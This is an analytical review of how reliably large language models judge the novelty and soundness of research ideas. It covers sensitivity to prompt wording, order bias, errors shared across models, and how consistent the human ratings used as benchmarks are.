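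Newer models did better than older ones in tests that gave both the same items. In Gu and Krenn's study, GPT-4o scored 67.4% and the older GPT-3.5 scored 60.4%. Before testing research ideas, Si and colleagues had models guess which of two papers, rewritten as proposals, ICLR had accepted. Claude 3 Opus guessed correctly 63.5% of the time and the newer Claude 3.5 Sonnet 71.4%, though both may have seen some of the papers in training.

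Yet Claude 3.5 Sonnet got only 53.3% on the new ideas written for the study. That was 18 points lower than its score on published papers, a drop more than twice as large as its improvement over Claude 3 Opus. The reviewers' agreement fell by a similar amount, from 71.9% for ICLR papers to 56.1% for the new ideas. The tests weren't identical, but the type of item seems to have mattered at least as much as the model.

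The newer judge in *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning* did about as well as the human baseline on some measures when tested on ideas from the same 2024 study. That may be progress, but the newer judge rated novelty, while the 2024 test used the reviewers' overall scores. Newer models can also disagree sharply with people. When Sinhahajari and colleagues asked which research questions were less obvious, agreement between experts was 60%, but agreement between experts and models was as low as 22%.

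The choice of items in Ma and colleagues' study may also make the models' agreement with people look stronger than it is. Every pair used to compare the models' verdicts with people's included a proposal from InsightAgents. On novelty, neither the people nor the models preferred the rival's proposal more than 7% of the time, so a judge that always chose InsightAgents without reading the proposals would rarely have contradicted either group. The people and the models clearly agreed that InsightAgents' proposals were more novel than its rivals'. But these comparisons don't test whether a judge can rank proposals from the same system, which is what a team needs if it uses one system to generate a hundred proposals.

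## Does a model's ranking survive a change of wording?

Anyone who uses an LLM judge has to write instructions for it, and two people will rarely word them the same way. If the judge ranks the ideas differently when the instructions are reworded, a published figure for how well it agrees with people applies only to that judge with that prompt, and a team that writes its own prompt can't rely on the figure.

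### What repeating a prompt measures

When Shaer and colleagues ran GPT-4 29 times on the students' ideas, they kept the instructions the same. This kind of repetition measures how much a judge's scores vary by chance from run to run. It can't measure how much they depend on the instructions, as Zhu points out, because the researcher never varies those. (People's scores for an unchanged idea also shift, as Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, found in the Duke study.)

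A simple model separates the two effects:

score = value of the idea + effect of this wording on this idea + run-to-run noise

Here "value" is the average score the judge would give an idea over all reasonable wordings. Suppose the variances due to value, wording and noise are 4, 2 and 3. Averaging 30 runs of one prompt cuts the noise variance to 0.1, so a second batch of 30 runs with the same prompt would correlate with the first at 6/6.1, or 0.98. A batch of 30 runs with a new wording would correlate with the first at only 4/6.1, or 0.66. If the researcher spread the 30 runs evenly over five wordings, the wording variance would fall to 0.4, and the correlation with a similar batch using five other wordings would be 4/4.5, or 0.89.

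Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, measured both effects in 25 judges. They sent each item to a judge twice with one instruction and twice with a reworded one, for example replacing "factually correct" with "accurate". When scoring summaries from 1 to 5 for coherence, Llama 3 8B, a small model, gave identical scores whenever the prompt was identical, but rewording the instruction changed a third of its scores. Across judges, rewording lowered agreement on coherence by 18 percentage points more than repetition did. On three tasks with only two possible answers, the extra drop was 3 to 6 points. Much of the difference between coherence and these tasks comes from its wider scale, because grouping the coherence scores into high and low reduced the 18 points to 7.

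Close comparisons are less stable. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two small OpenAI models to compare pairs of answers of similar quality. On average, 13.6% of a model's 50 verdicts on a pair disagreed with its majority verdict. Switching to an equivalent prompt changed the majority verdict in a quarter of the cases tested, although some of those changes were probably noise.

Repeating the same request sometimes doesn't even measure the noise in a model's answers. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) reports that an online service answered 99.8% of repeated requests with a stored copy of the earlier reply, which would make any judge look perfectly self-consistent.

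### Six judges and 154 pairs of research ideas

The most detailed test on research ideas is *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, by Noy Sternlicht and colleagues. They first used Claude Opus 4.6 to find passages where reviewers of ICLR 2026 submissions affirmed or disputed a paper's originality. A human annotator agreed with the model on 47 of 50 passages.

The team labeled a paper novel if most reviewers praised its originality, none disputed it, and ICLR accepted it with a rating in the top tenth of its research area. They labeled a paper less novel if most reviewers disputed its originality, none affirmed it, and ICLR rejected it with a rating in the bottom tenth. This left 154 novel papers and 145 less novel ones. The judges saw only the abstracts, without experimental results.

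In a second set of pairs, the team replaced the less novel papers with ideas from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model got the name of a research area and one attempt at each idea, with no access to the literature. The team assumed that all these ideas were less novel than the 154 novel papers.

Three Claude models and three GPT models acted as judges. Each compared every pair of ideas six times, three in each order, and the idea with more votes won. A 3–3 split counted as a tie. The standard prompt included a definition of novelty and a warning against rewarding ideas that merely combine known methods. The team then changed one thing at a time, such as the prompt, the amount of reasoning or the format of the ideas.

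Three of the alternative prompts were only a few sentences long:

- **"Judged novel"** told the judge that conference reviewers had found one idea novel and the other not, and asked which was which.
- **"Is novel"** left out the reviewers and asked which idea is novel.
- **"Judged more novel"** told the judge that reviewers had found one idea more novel than the other, and asked which.

The table gives the share of pairs in which each judge chose the human idea over the generated one. Ties count as failures.

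| Judge | Standard prompt | "Judged novel" | "Is novel" | "Judged more novel" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39.6% | 60.4% | 36.4% | 33.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 63.0% | 92.2% | 58.4% | 60.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 86.4% | 100% | 72.7% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 63.0% | 79.2% | 56.5% | 50.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.0% | 81.8% | 76.0% | 59.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77.9% | 93.5% | 40.9% | 59.7% |

Deleting the sentence about reviewers lowered GPT-5.4's accuracy by 52.6 points and changed its verdict on 55.8% of the pairs, mostly from one idea to the other. With "judged novel", GPT-5.4 chose the generated idea in 6 pairs and declared a tie in 4, while with "is novel" it chose the generated idea in 76. In at least 66 of those 76 pairs, it had chosen the human idea with "judged novel".

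The same deletion cost GPT-5.2 only 6 points. Other changes helped some judges and hurt others. When the judges rated ideas one at a time, removing the warning about strung-together methods raised Sonnet 4.5's score by 12.7 points and lowered Opus 4.5's by 8.2. (The score is macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 100 and gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies novel and non-novel ideas.)

Testing only on human papers would have been misleading about which judge was less affected by the wording. On pairs of human papers, deleting the sentence about reviewers lowered GPT-5.4's score by about 7 points and Opus 4.6's by about 21. On pairs with a generated idea, GPT-5.4 lost almost twice as many points as Opus 4.6.

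Opus 4.6's 21-point drop on human papers came entirely from ties, which rose from 11.0% to 35.7% of pairs with the new prompt. Its choices didn't get worse, since it picked the less novel paper in 6.5% of pairs, down from 10.4%. But a judge that ties on a third of the pairs still leaves much of the ranking undecided.

### Does the result depend on the labels?

The accuracy figures are valid only if the generated ideas really were less novel than the human ones. To check this, Sternlicht and colleagues asked a computer science professor to judge 30 pairs without knowing who or what had written each idea. They chose difficult pairs, including 25 that Opus 4.6 had failed to get right. The professor preferred the human idea in all 30 and considered none of the generated ideas novel.

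This is good support for the labels, but it comes from one person. The professor received the judges' standard instructions, including the warning about strung-together methods, so the result partly depends on that definition of novelty. Even with no disagreements in 30 pairs, the labels could be wrong for nearly 10% of pairs like these. That much error could obscure a difference of a few points between two prompts, but it couldn't explain a difference of 52.6 points.

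We can detect this instability without the labels. If two prompts differ in wording but not in meaning, and a judge rates A as more novel than B with one prompt but B as more novel than A with the other, one of those verdicts must be wrong, even if we don't know which.

### Were the judges answering different questions?

GPT-5.4 could in principle have changed its answer when the prompt changed and been right both times, because reviewers make mistakes, so predicting which idea they called novel isn't quite the same as deciding which idea is novel. Sternlicht and colleagues accept that their prompts aren't equivalent, but argue that someone building a judge could reasonably choose any of them for the same purpose.

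This objection doesn't explain the gap between the "judged novel" and "judged more novel" prompts. If reviewers called one idea novel and the other not novel, they judged the first more novel, so the right answer is the same for both prompts. Yet GPT-5.4 chose the human idea 93.5% of the time with one prompt and 59.7% with the other.

The "judged novel" prompt may have helped judges identify the real submission, though, by telling them that only one of the two ideas impressed conference reviewers. That would explain why it improved every judge's results on pairs with a generated idea but made little difference on pairs of human papers. To reduce differences in writing style, the team rewrote all the ideas as short plans with a purpose and a mechanism. GPT-5.4 then chose the human idea 90.3% of the time with "judged novel" and 22.1% with "is novel", an even larger gap. Differences in content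 remained, so the judges could still have been choosing ideas by their apparent source.

Judges also don't reliably follow changes in the grading criteria. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports a test that reversed the meaning of the criteria for grading answers to health questions. The verdicts should have reversed too, but did in only 16.8% of pairs with answers from the model Gemma and 32.2% of those with answers from Llama.

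Prompts don't always matter this much. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) compared three common prompt styles and found that they contributed little variation compared with other sources. Bellibatlu and colleagues found only small effects when judges chose between a relevant passage and one that a person had explicitly rejected. Ideas may be more sensitive, probably both because the better option is less obvious and because Sternlicht and colleagues changed more than the phrasing.

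### Comparing two systems

Researchers often use an LLM judge to decide which of two systems generates more novel ideas. Sternlicht and colleagues tested this practice by pairing ideas from a stronger and a weaker model in the same family, such as Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5. Since nobody knew which ideas were more novel, the team counted how many verdicts changed with the prompt. Each change of prompt altered 24–34% of the verdicts, averaged over the six judges.

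As a judge, Sonnet 4.5 preferred Opus 4.5's ideas to its own in 38.3% of pairs with the standard prompt and 66.9% with the "judged novel" wording. The GPT judges were steadier. Changing the prompt changed 13–25% of their verdicts, but most of the changes canceled out, so the stronger system's share of wins never moved by more than 7.1 points. That may be good enough for a researcher who only wants to know which system is better, but it is less reassuring for a team choosing individual ideas, because the prompt affects which ideas win.

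Some of these changes are probably run-to-run noise. The study doesn't report how many verdicts would change on a rerun of the same prompt, but its data and code are public (Wiggers, 2026, *Can we trust LLMs to judge whether a research idea is novel?*), so somebody could measure this. Noise is a poor explanation for GPT-5.4's 52.6-point drop, because random changes would go in both directions.

### More reasoning and more reading

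Having the judges reason for longer or read related work first did not help much. Reducing their reasoning effort from high to low lowered their scores by at most 7 points and sometimes raised them.

The team also tried retrieval, giving the judge abstracts of five related papers for each idea. The largest gain was 16 points, for Opus 4.5 on pairs with a generated idea, but most judges gained little and some did worse. To find out why, the team read ten cases in which retrieval had changed GPT-5.4's verdict from correct to wrong.

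In some cases, GPT-5.4 matched each part of a novel idea to a different retrieved paper and classified the whole as a direct combination of existing work. Without retrieval, it had also identified the parts as familiar but classified the combination as original. Retrieval also caused the opposite mistake. One generated idea proposed learning representations of taste and smell from text, images and molecular structure. GPT-5.4 at first described it as a broad mix of known components, but classified it as novel after finding that none of the five retrieved papers covered the whole idea. The retrieval prompt may have contributed to this mistake by defining novelty in relation to the papers provided.

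GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer model, had no limit on web searches but scored 11 points lower than Opus 4.6 did with ordinary retrieval, and it cost ten times as much. Because the test changed both the model and the search method, it doesn't show how much searching helped GPT-5.6 Sol.

Two systems built to judge novelty also did poorly. The Idea Novelty Checker, from *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas* (Shahid, Radensky and colleagues, 2025), retrieves papers, ranks them by relevance and compares the idea with the best matches. The AI Scientist's novelty judge searches repeatedly before deciding. The cheapest ordinary prompt beat both by 8 to 29 points and cost up to 32 times less. Several of the researchers who ran this comparison had built the Idea Novelty Checker, so they had little reason to make it look bad.

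Retrieval may work better on full papers. *Beyond Not Novel Enough* describes a system that extracts a paper's content, summarizes related work and then compares the two. Its conclusions about novelty agreed with reviewers' on 75.3% of 182 ICLR submissions, a much higher rate than for other LLM judges. However, a judge's agreement with reviewers can be high with one prompt and low with another.

### The order of the ideas

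Anand found that in pairwise judging, an AI system's answers won 8.6 percentage points more often when the judge saw them first.

The direction of this bias can change even for a single model. GPT-4o-mini favored the first answer on 21 of 29 questions in Yagubyan's study, but mostly favored the second on the news summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026). Claude Haiku 4.5 had a stronger preference for the second summary there. Among the 908 pairs where changing the order affected its verdict, it chose whichever summary came second in both orders for 794 pairs, and whichever came first for one. Researchers therefore can't correct for position by subtracting a standard amount.

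The usual solution is to show each pair in both orders. Suppose a judge scores idea A 2 points above idea B but adds 3 points to whichever idea comes first. It will choose A when A comes first and B when B comes first, so the pair ties. If A's advantage were 4 points, A would win both times. Using both orders stops position from deciding the winner, but it turns close comparisons into ties. These may be the comparisons a team cares about most, since the best ideas in a pool are often close in quality.

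Scoring ideas one at a time doesn't entirely avoid the problem. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) examines whether judges favor scores at particular positions in the list of options. With five options, swapping two isn't enough, so the paper proposes running the judge several times, with each score appearing equally often in each position.

Averaging over both orders can't remove a preference that stays the same in both. GPT-5.4's verdicts already combined six calls in two orders, but a different prompt still changed more than half of the verdicts. Averaging over several prompts would help, but the result would depend on which prompts the researcher chose.

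The effect of an idea's own wording is harder to remove by averaging. In *Are explicit novelty claims in research abstracts associated with higher ChatGPT scores?*, Kousha and Thelwall (2026) compared ChatGPT's scores for 99,245 journal articles. Articles whose abstracts contained phrases claiming novelty scored higher on average, and in 30 of 34 fields the difference was larger for originality than for significance or rigor. This doesn't prove that the phrases raised the scores, because the articles that claimed novelty may have been more novel. Testing that would require adding and removing the claims while keeping the research the same.

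## Do models share errors that people do not?

Averaging over runs, orders and prompts can't remove an error that a model judge makes every time, and neither can adding other models that make the same error. To find such errors, researchers have to check how often models and people disagree and in which direction.

### Research questions that impressed only the models

Sinhahajari and colleagues built RQ-Bench by using language models to work out 1,434 research questions that 746 recent computer science papers had set out to answer. Six models then read the earlier work behind each question and wrote five questions of their own. Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored every question from 0 to 3 on originality, non-obviousness and how well it addressed a gap in the literature.

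Averaged over both judges, the best of GPT-5.5's five questions scored 2.79 for originality, compared with 2.03 for the authors' question. For non-obviousness, both judges scored one of GPT-5.5's questions above the authors' in 27.2% of cases when given the questions one at a time, and in 49.1% when given them together.

Two experts then compared questions for 50 cases without knowing which came from GPT-5.5. They judged non-obviousness, using the same rubric as the models.

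| Evaluator | Preferred GPT-5.5's question | Preferred the authors' question | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 14% | 78% | 8% |
| Expert 2 | 38% | 56% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82% | 8% | 10% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 52% | 18% | 30% |

The two models gave the same verdict 52% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 60% of the time. An expert and a model agreed only 22–40% of the time.

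These percentages reflect both a general preference for one source and agreement about particular questions. Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement expected from the general preferences alone. Calculated from the published figures, kappa is 0.21 between the experts, 0.09 between the models, and 0.03 to 0.06 between experts and models. With 50 cases, each value could be off by 0.1 to 0.3. So the models mostly shared a general preference for generated questions and hardly agreed about which ones were the exceptions.

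Some of that preference may come from the test's design, which compared five generated questions with one from the authors. A judge who thought all six equally good, and scored them with a little random noise and no ties, would rank a generated question first five times out of six, or 83% of the time. Gemini's 82% is therefore weak evidence that it favors generated questions. The experts' preference for the authors' questions is harder to dismiss, because picking the best of five could only have helped GPT-5.5.

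### Favoring AI text, or applying different standards?

A judge might prefer a generated question because of how it is written, or because the judge and the experts differ over what counts as novel. To tell these apart, a researcher can have people and models each write up both kinds of idea. Suppose a judge gives these average scores:

| | A person writes it up | A model writes it up |
|---|---|---|
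| Idea from a person | 5 | 6 |
| Idea from a model | 5 | 6 |

This judge favors AI-written text, scoring it one point higher no matter who had the idea. If it instead gave 5s across the top row and 6s across the bottom, it would be responding to the ideas. The experts' scores for the same four combinations would then show whether the experts had different standards from the judge.

RQ-Bench happens to include part of this design. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the final wording of the authors' questions when it reconstructed them from the papers, so the judges were comparing two pieces of AI writing. A general preference for AI prose is therefore a poor explanation of their choices. The judges also weren't favoring their own work in the expert test, because GPT-5.5 wrote the generated questions.

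The evidence that models and experts apply different standards is stronger. The experts complained that many generated questions were narrow, amounting to small changes to an earlier paper. Sinhahajari and colleagues asked the two model judges whether each question stayed too close to a single paper, dataset or metric. Gemini rated the authors' question less restricted in 82% of the 50 cases and DeepSeek in 90%, even though the generated side again had five chances. The judges could evidently detect narrowness when asked, but didn't count it against a question's novelty.

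The team then changed the instructions to get broader questions from Gemini. By Gemini's own scoring, its new questions were as broad as the authors', but its originality score fell from 2.39 to 1.90. In another 50 cases, one expert still preferred the authors' questions 62% of the time and the other 56%. This time the two models' agreement with each other had a kappa of 0.42, while their agreement with either expert was at most 0.06. That looks more like the models shared a view of particular questions that the experts didn't hold.

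Sinhahajari and colleagues also point out that, in the first test, the judges' verdicts on narrowness matched one expert's verdicts on non-obviousness 72–76% of the time. But always choosing the authors' question would have matched that expert 78% of the time. Narrowness may explain why the experts generally preferred the authors' questions, but it didn't predict the exceptions.

### Too willing to approve

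Novelty is partly a matter of taste, so a disagreement about it may not be an error. Whether an experiment can test its hypothesis is less subjective. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used 1,099 machine learning papers submitted to ICLR on which reviewers had largely agreed, 641 with high soundness scores and 458 with low ones. A model reduced each paper to a proposal without results, and twelve models then classified the proposals.

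With a standard prompt, the models approved 91.8% of the sound proposals but also 74.0% of the unsound ones. With a harsher prompt to reject any proposal that wasn't clearly strong, they approved only 19.9% of the unsound proposals but also only 36.2% of the sound ones, and GPT-5.4 rejected every proposal.

The original reviewers had seen the full papers, so they may have spotted problems that only the results revealed. To check this, Ho and colleagues recruited 12 researchers to judge 327 of the proposals with the results hidden, one researcher per proposal. The models, given the standard prompt, still approved 64.8% of the proposals that these researchers judged unsound.

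The published percentages also make it possible to work out how the researchers themselves did against the original reviewers, which gives a human comparison on the same 327 proposals:

| Who judged the proposals | Approved of those reviewers found unsound | Approved of those reviewers found sound | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | 8% | 58% | 50 points |
| Models, standard prompt | 65% | 84% | 18 points |
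| Models, harsher prompt | 16% | 27% | 11 points |

The researchers rarely accepted proposals that reviewers had found unsound, which was the models' typical mistake. They more often erred by rejecting sound proposals, turning down 42% of them. They still separated the two groups by 50 points, compared with 38 for the best single model, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the standard prompt. The researchers and the original reviewers may share some professional habits, which would inflate the researchers' result, but a 50-point gap is still considerably larger than an 18-point one.

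The gap matters more for a ranking than the approval rate does, because equal leniency toward every proposal doesn't change their order. The harsher prompt mostly changed the threshold for approval. On the full set, it changed the approval rates drastically but only reduced the average gap from 18 points to 16.

Some models that approve too many proposals may therefore still rank them fairly well. Claude Opus 4.6 approved 72% of the unsound proposals and 97% of the sound ones. If its underlying scores for the two groups followed bell curves of equal width, it would rank a sound proposal above an unsound one about 83% of the time. A real pool would be harder to rank, because Ho and colleagues left out proposals with middling scores.

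The models could detect flaws. When the team inserted severe mismatches between hypothesis and experiment into 100 sound proposals, GPT-5.4's approval rate dropped from 77% to 1%. However, an evaluator that searched the literature for related work was still too optimistic, approving 66% of the unsound proposals at its strictest setting.

### Scores that crowd the middle

Models tend to be too cautious when they score novelty. In *Think-Probe-Respond*, Schopf, Schreieder and Aizawa (2026) tested six models on RINoBench, the set of 1,381 research ideas introduced in *Is this Idea Novel?* Each idea has a human novelty score from 1 to 5 and a written justification. Five of the models never correctly gave an idea a 1 or a 5, and the sixth, Gemini 3 Pro, did so only occasionally.

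The models' written reasons were much closer to the experts' than their scores were. They covered roughly 60–80% of the points in the experts' justifications, such as overlaps with earlier work. A model could therefore list most of the reasons an idea was unoriginal and still score it a 3.

A judge whose scores crowd toward the middle of the scale can still produce a good ranking. Suppose it gives a 2 to every idea that deserves a 1 or 2, and a 4 to every idea that deserves a 4 or 5. It gets every extreme score wrong but never puts a worse idea above a better one. However, it gives outstanding ideas the same score as good ones, and telling those apart is often the reason for ranking them.

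Schopf and colleagues suspected that the models' internal activity contained more information about novelty than their scores did. They had nine open models reason about each idea without giving a score. A simple statistical classifier then predicted the human score from the model's internal activity at the end of its reasoning. The classifier's macro-F1, which weights all five scores equally, ranged from 20.0 to 25.2 out of 100 across the nine models, compared with 15.1 to 17.1 for the six models that gave scores directly.

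This supports the idea that useful information gets lost between the reasoning and the score. But the classifier learned from human scores, so some of the improvement may come from copying how these reviewers used the scale. A macro-F1 of 25 is still low, so poor use of the scale can't be the whole problem.

### Do claims of novelty raise the score?

Model judges may also respond to an abstract's claims about itself. In Kousha and Thelwall's study of journal articles, 17.5% of abstracts contained at least one of 282 phrases that claim novelty, such as "an innovative approach". ChatGPT scored these articles about 0.1 points higher on average, on a four-point scale, and up to 0.13 points higher for originality.

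Kousha and Thelwall used department average scores from the UK's national research assessment to check whether human assessors rewarded the same articles as ChatGPT, because the scores for individual articles had been deleted. In 33 of 34 fields, ChatGPT ranked articles with novelty phrases higher, relative to their department's average, than articles without them. But a department's average can't show whether a particular article was better than others from the same department. The study is also correlational, so it can't show that the phrases raised the scores.

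Experiments are better evidence that wording affects scores. Kousha and Thelwall describe one in which language models rewrote 120 ICLR submissions to make the novelty claims bolder or more cautious. AI reviewers generally gave bolder versions higher scores and cautious versions lower ones, although the effect varied by model. *Position*, a 2026 paper that argues against automating peer review, also reports that rewriting a paper with a language model could significantly raise its scores from AI reviewers. Human reviewers would have to score the same rewritten papers to show whether people make this mistake less often.

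### What extra judges add when their errors are correlated

Using several models seems like an obvious remedy, but it helps only to the extent that they make different errors. Suppose each of k judges has an error variance of σ², and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of ρ. The variance of the sum of their errors is kσ² + k(k − 1)ρσ². Dividing by k² gives the variance for their average:

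variance of the average error = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/k

Averaging more judges reduces their independent error but not the error they share. If eight judges each have an error variance of 4 and their errors have a correlation of 0.3, their average has an error variance of 1.55, of which 1.2 is shared and 0.35 is independent. With eight independent judges, it would be 0.5. Since 4/1.55 is about 2.6, the eight correlated judges are only as accurate as 2.6 independent ones.

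| Number of judges | Error variance, ρ = 0 | Error variance, ρ = 0.1 | Error variance, ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 1.60 | 2.13 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.85 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.44 | 1.23 |

If the correlation between judges' errors (ρ) is 0.3, going from eight judges to a hundred adds little. Any number of such judges is equivalent to at most 1/ρ, or about 3.3, independent judges.

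### Eight models worth three reviewers

*Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Yuxiang Wei, Jonas Mueller and colleagues, 2026) measured this by comparing eight models from different families with the original human reviewers of 1,404 submissions to six machine learning conferences. Individually, the models agreed with a human reviewer about as well as another human did, but all eight together were equivalent to only 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers.

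If each model is as accurate as one reviewer and the reviewers' errors are independent, the formula gives a correlation of 0.24 to 0.33 between the models' errors. The true figure is probably higher, because reviewers' errors are somewhat correlated too. Wei and colleagues found that the models' errors were two to four times as correlated as the reviewers'. The eight models' reviews together still missed 33–47% of the weaknesses that people had raised.

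After the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings, according to Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026). Discussion in the NIH panels similarly produced agreement within each panel but not between panels. Wei and colleagues also tried six remedies, including more varied models and instructions that discouraged conformity, but none both restored independent judgment and improved the AI panel's scores.

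In another test, nine models acted as the senior reviewer who makes the final decision. They disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of submissions when they read AI reviews and 5.8% when they read human reviews. Part of that difference arises because the conference had based its decisions on the human reviews.

### Why models from different companies agree

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question had three wrong answers and the models chose among them at random, they would match 33% of the time. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies. A team that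 picks the best model from each company may therefore get less variety than it expects.

Models may share some errors only because certain questions are hard. Zinner (2026), in *When Do Diverse Models Fail Together?*, found that a measure of agreement between models dropped from 0.498 to about zero after adjusting for each item's difficulty. This is a good reason to be suspicious of raw agreement figures. It is a weaker objection to Wei and colleagues' result, because they compared models with people on the same submissions, and a paper that is hard for everyone should make errors more correlated within both groups.

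Some biases differ between models, including how harshly they judge. In *Major Revision, Minor Accountability* (Hamroun, 2026), four models reviewed 200 articles already published in leading journals. One recommended major revision or rejection for 17.5% of the articles, and another for all of them. Converting each model's scores to ranks would remove these differences in harshness, but not a shared tendency to overrate a particular kind of idea.

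Pooling the flaws that several models find is more useful than averaging their scores. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system found 71, and all the systems together found 93, because an error counted as found if even one system caught it. A vote or an average could have hidden an error that only one system caught. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. The study didn't count false alarms, which would also add up with more systems.

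Panels of models can also do well when the question is narrow and factual. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), a panel of models decided whether AI-written reviews had detected planted errors. One of the study's authors checked 132 of the decisions, all on one reviewed paper, without seeing the panel's verdicts, and agreed with 127 (96%). In all five disagreements, the panel gave a review credit that the author would not have given. Five cases are too few to establish a bias, but the direction of disagreements is worth checking even when agreement is this high.

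### When the models may be right

Most of these studies count a departure from human ratings as an error, even though the human raters are sometimes wrong. If all eight of Wei and colleagues' models gave an idea low scores because of a fatal flaw that the reviewers had missed, those scores would count as a correlated error. The main measure of missed weaknesses also gives the models no credit for valid concerns that only they raised.

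AI reviews can be better than human ones in some respects. *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compared AI reviews with reviews by well-paid experts, chosen for their unusually high quality. The AI review ranked higher in 87–100% of pairs. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) reports that former journal editors also preferred the AI reviews in most cases, which suggests that the result isn't only due to an AI judge sharing the AI reviewers' tastes. But a model can list an article's weaknesses well and still give it too high a score, much as the models did on RINoBench.

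Researchers can test whether a judge's departure from the panel's average is a correction by asking more people. Suppose three raters give an idea an average of 3 and the judge gives it a 5. If twenty new raters average 4.5, the judge was closer than the first panel to what people generally think. But low averages tend to rise when new people rate the same ideas, because some of them were low by bad luck. Researchers should therefore also collect new ratings for ideas with the same panel average but a low score from the judge. If average ratings rise more for the ideas the judge scored highly, the judge's scores contained information that the panel's average lacked.

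To expose a mistake that nearly everyone makes, researchers need outside evidence, such as what happened when someone carried out the idea, or a reason that people can check. If a judge scores an idea low because a 2019 paper already tried it, an expert can read that paper. Experts should see the strongest reasons on both sides without knowing which came from the judge, or the test will partly measure how persuasive the judge is. To run this test on RQ-Bench, researchers would return to the cases where both models preferred the generated question and give new experts the earlier papers and the arguments for each question.

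## Can human ratings be made consistent enough to test a judge?

When a judge disagrees with people who also disagree with each other, it is hard to tell who is wrong. Adding raters reduces the noise, but experts are expensive. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tried a cheaper approach with proposals for AI safety research, which studies how to understand and reduce risks from AI systems. They had researchers discuss their ratings in pairs, then kept only the clearest judgments, which left a test of 92 pairs of proposals. Other researchers agree with the test's answers an estimated 77% of the time, while the best of 19 language models scored 60%.

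### Ten researchers and 135 proposals

Baig and colleagues started with 93 project proposals that researchers had written for a fellowship at the AI company Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6 inferred questions that could have led to these proposals, and the team added some questions of its own. Opus 4.6 then wrote many new proposals and helped narrow them down to three for each of 45 questions, partly by favoring those that resembled the human ones.

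Ten AI safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, rated the 135 proposals. Four of them worked on each question. Each first worked alone, scoring the question's three proposals from 1 (a typical idea from a language model) to 5 (worthy of an experienced full-time researcher) and describing their confidence as weak, medium or strong. The four then split into pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their own scores.

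This design let the team compare each researcher with the two members of the other pair, who hadn't been part of the same conversation. Before discussion, researchers from different pairs preferred the same proposal 53% of the time, barely more than chance. One reason may be that the proposals were close in quality, since 72% of overall scores were 2s or 3s.

### What the researchers disagreed about

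The team recorded the discussions and sorted 129 disagreements by their main cause:

| Main cause | Share |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as how well a technique would generalize | 23% |
| Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty | 21% |
| One person misread the proposal | 17% |
| One person didn't know about relevant earlier work | 9% |
| Both people found the text confusing | 6% |
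| It was unclear how closely a proposal had to answer the question | 5% |
| Other reasons | 19% |

These figures are rough, because a language model, Claude Fable 5, summarized the transcripts, drew up the categories and assigned the disagreements to them.

Raters can clear up a misreading or learn about an earlier paper by talking to each other, but misreadings and unfamiliarity with earlier work account for only 26% of the disagreements. Different expectations and different weights account for 44%, and people can discuss those at length without settling them. One researcher liked a proposal to check whether jailbreaks (tricks that bypass a model's safety training) leave detectable traces, because it was a simple first step. Her partner thought it lacked novelty, and they both kept their rankings even though they understood each other's reasons.

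### What discussion changed

The table shows how often researchers agreed with the held-out raters about two proposals for the same question.

| Researcher's confidence | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All judgments | 53% | 49% |

Discussion didn't raise agreement overall. The improvement from 53% to 68% that Baig and colleagues describe compares all judgments before discussion with only the strong-confidence ones afterwards. Among strong-confidence judgments, agreement rose from 59% to 68%. The 68% comes from 58 comparisons, so its 95% confidence interval is about 56% to 80%, and a nine-point rise could easily be due to chance.

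If the rise is real, discussion may have corrected some mistakes. Researchers may also have learned which of their opinions they could defend against objections, making "strong confidence" a better guide to which judgments to keep. In that case, the sound judgments would be concentrated in the strong-confidence group and agreement in the other groups would fall, as it does in the table.

Conformity within a pair is less likely to explain the higher agreement, because the held-out raters belonged to the other pair. Conformity could have raised agreement between pairs only if both discussions shifted ratings in the same direction, perhaps because some flaws are easier to argue about than others. In Carnes and Pier's NIH panels, discussion produced no agreement between panels.

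The team also checked whether averaging two people's scores works as well as having them discuss their ratings. They took the strong-confidence judgments from before discussion and averaged each researcher's scores with their partner's. Agreement with the held-out raters was 57%, compared with 68% after discussion. Baig and colleagues conclude that discussion adds information missing from the separate scores. That is plausible, but the 57% comes from only 44 comparisons, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −8 to 30 points.

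Agreement rose for all seven researchers who reported strong confidence after discussion, but one of them supplied 30 of the 58 comparisons, and that researcher's agreement rose by only two points. Agreement for the other six rose from about 52% to 75%, across a combined 28 comparisons.

### Keeping only the clearest pairs

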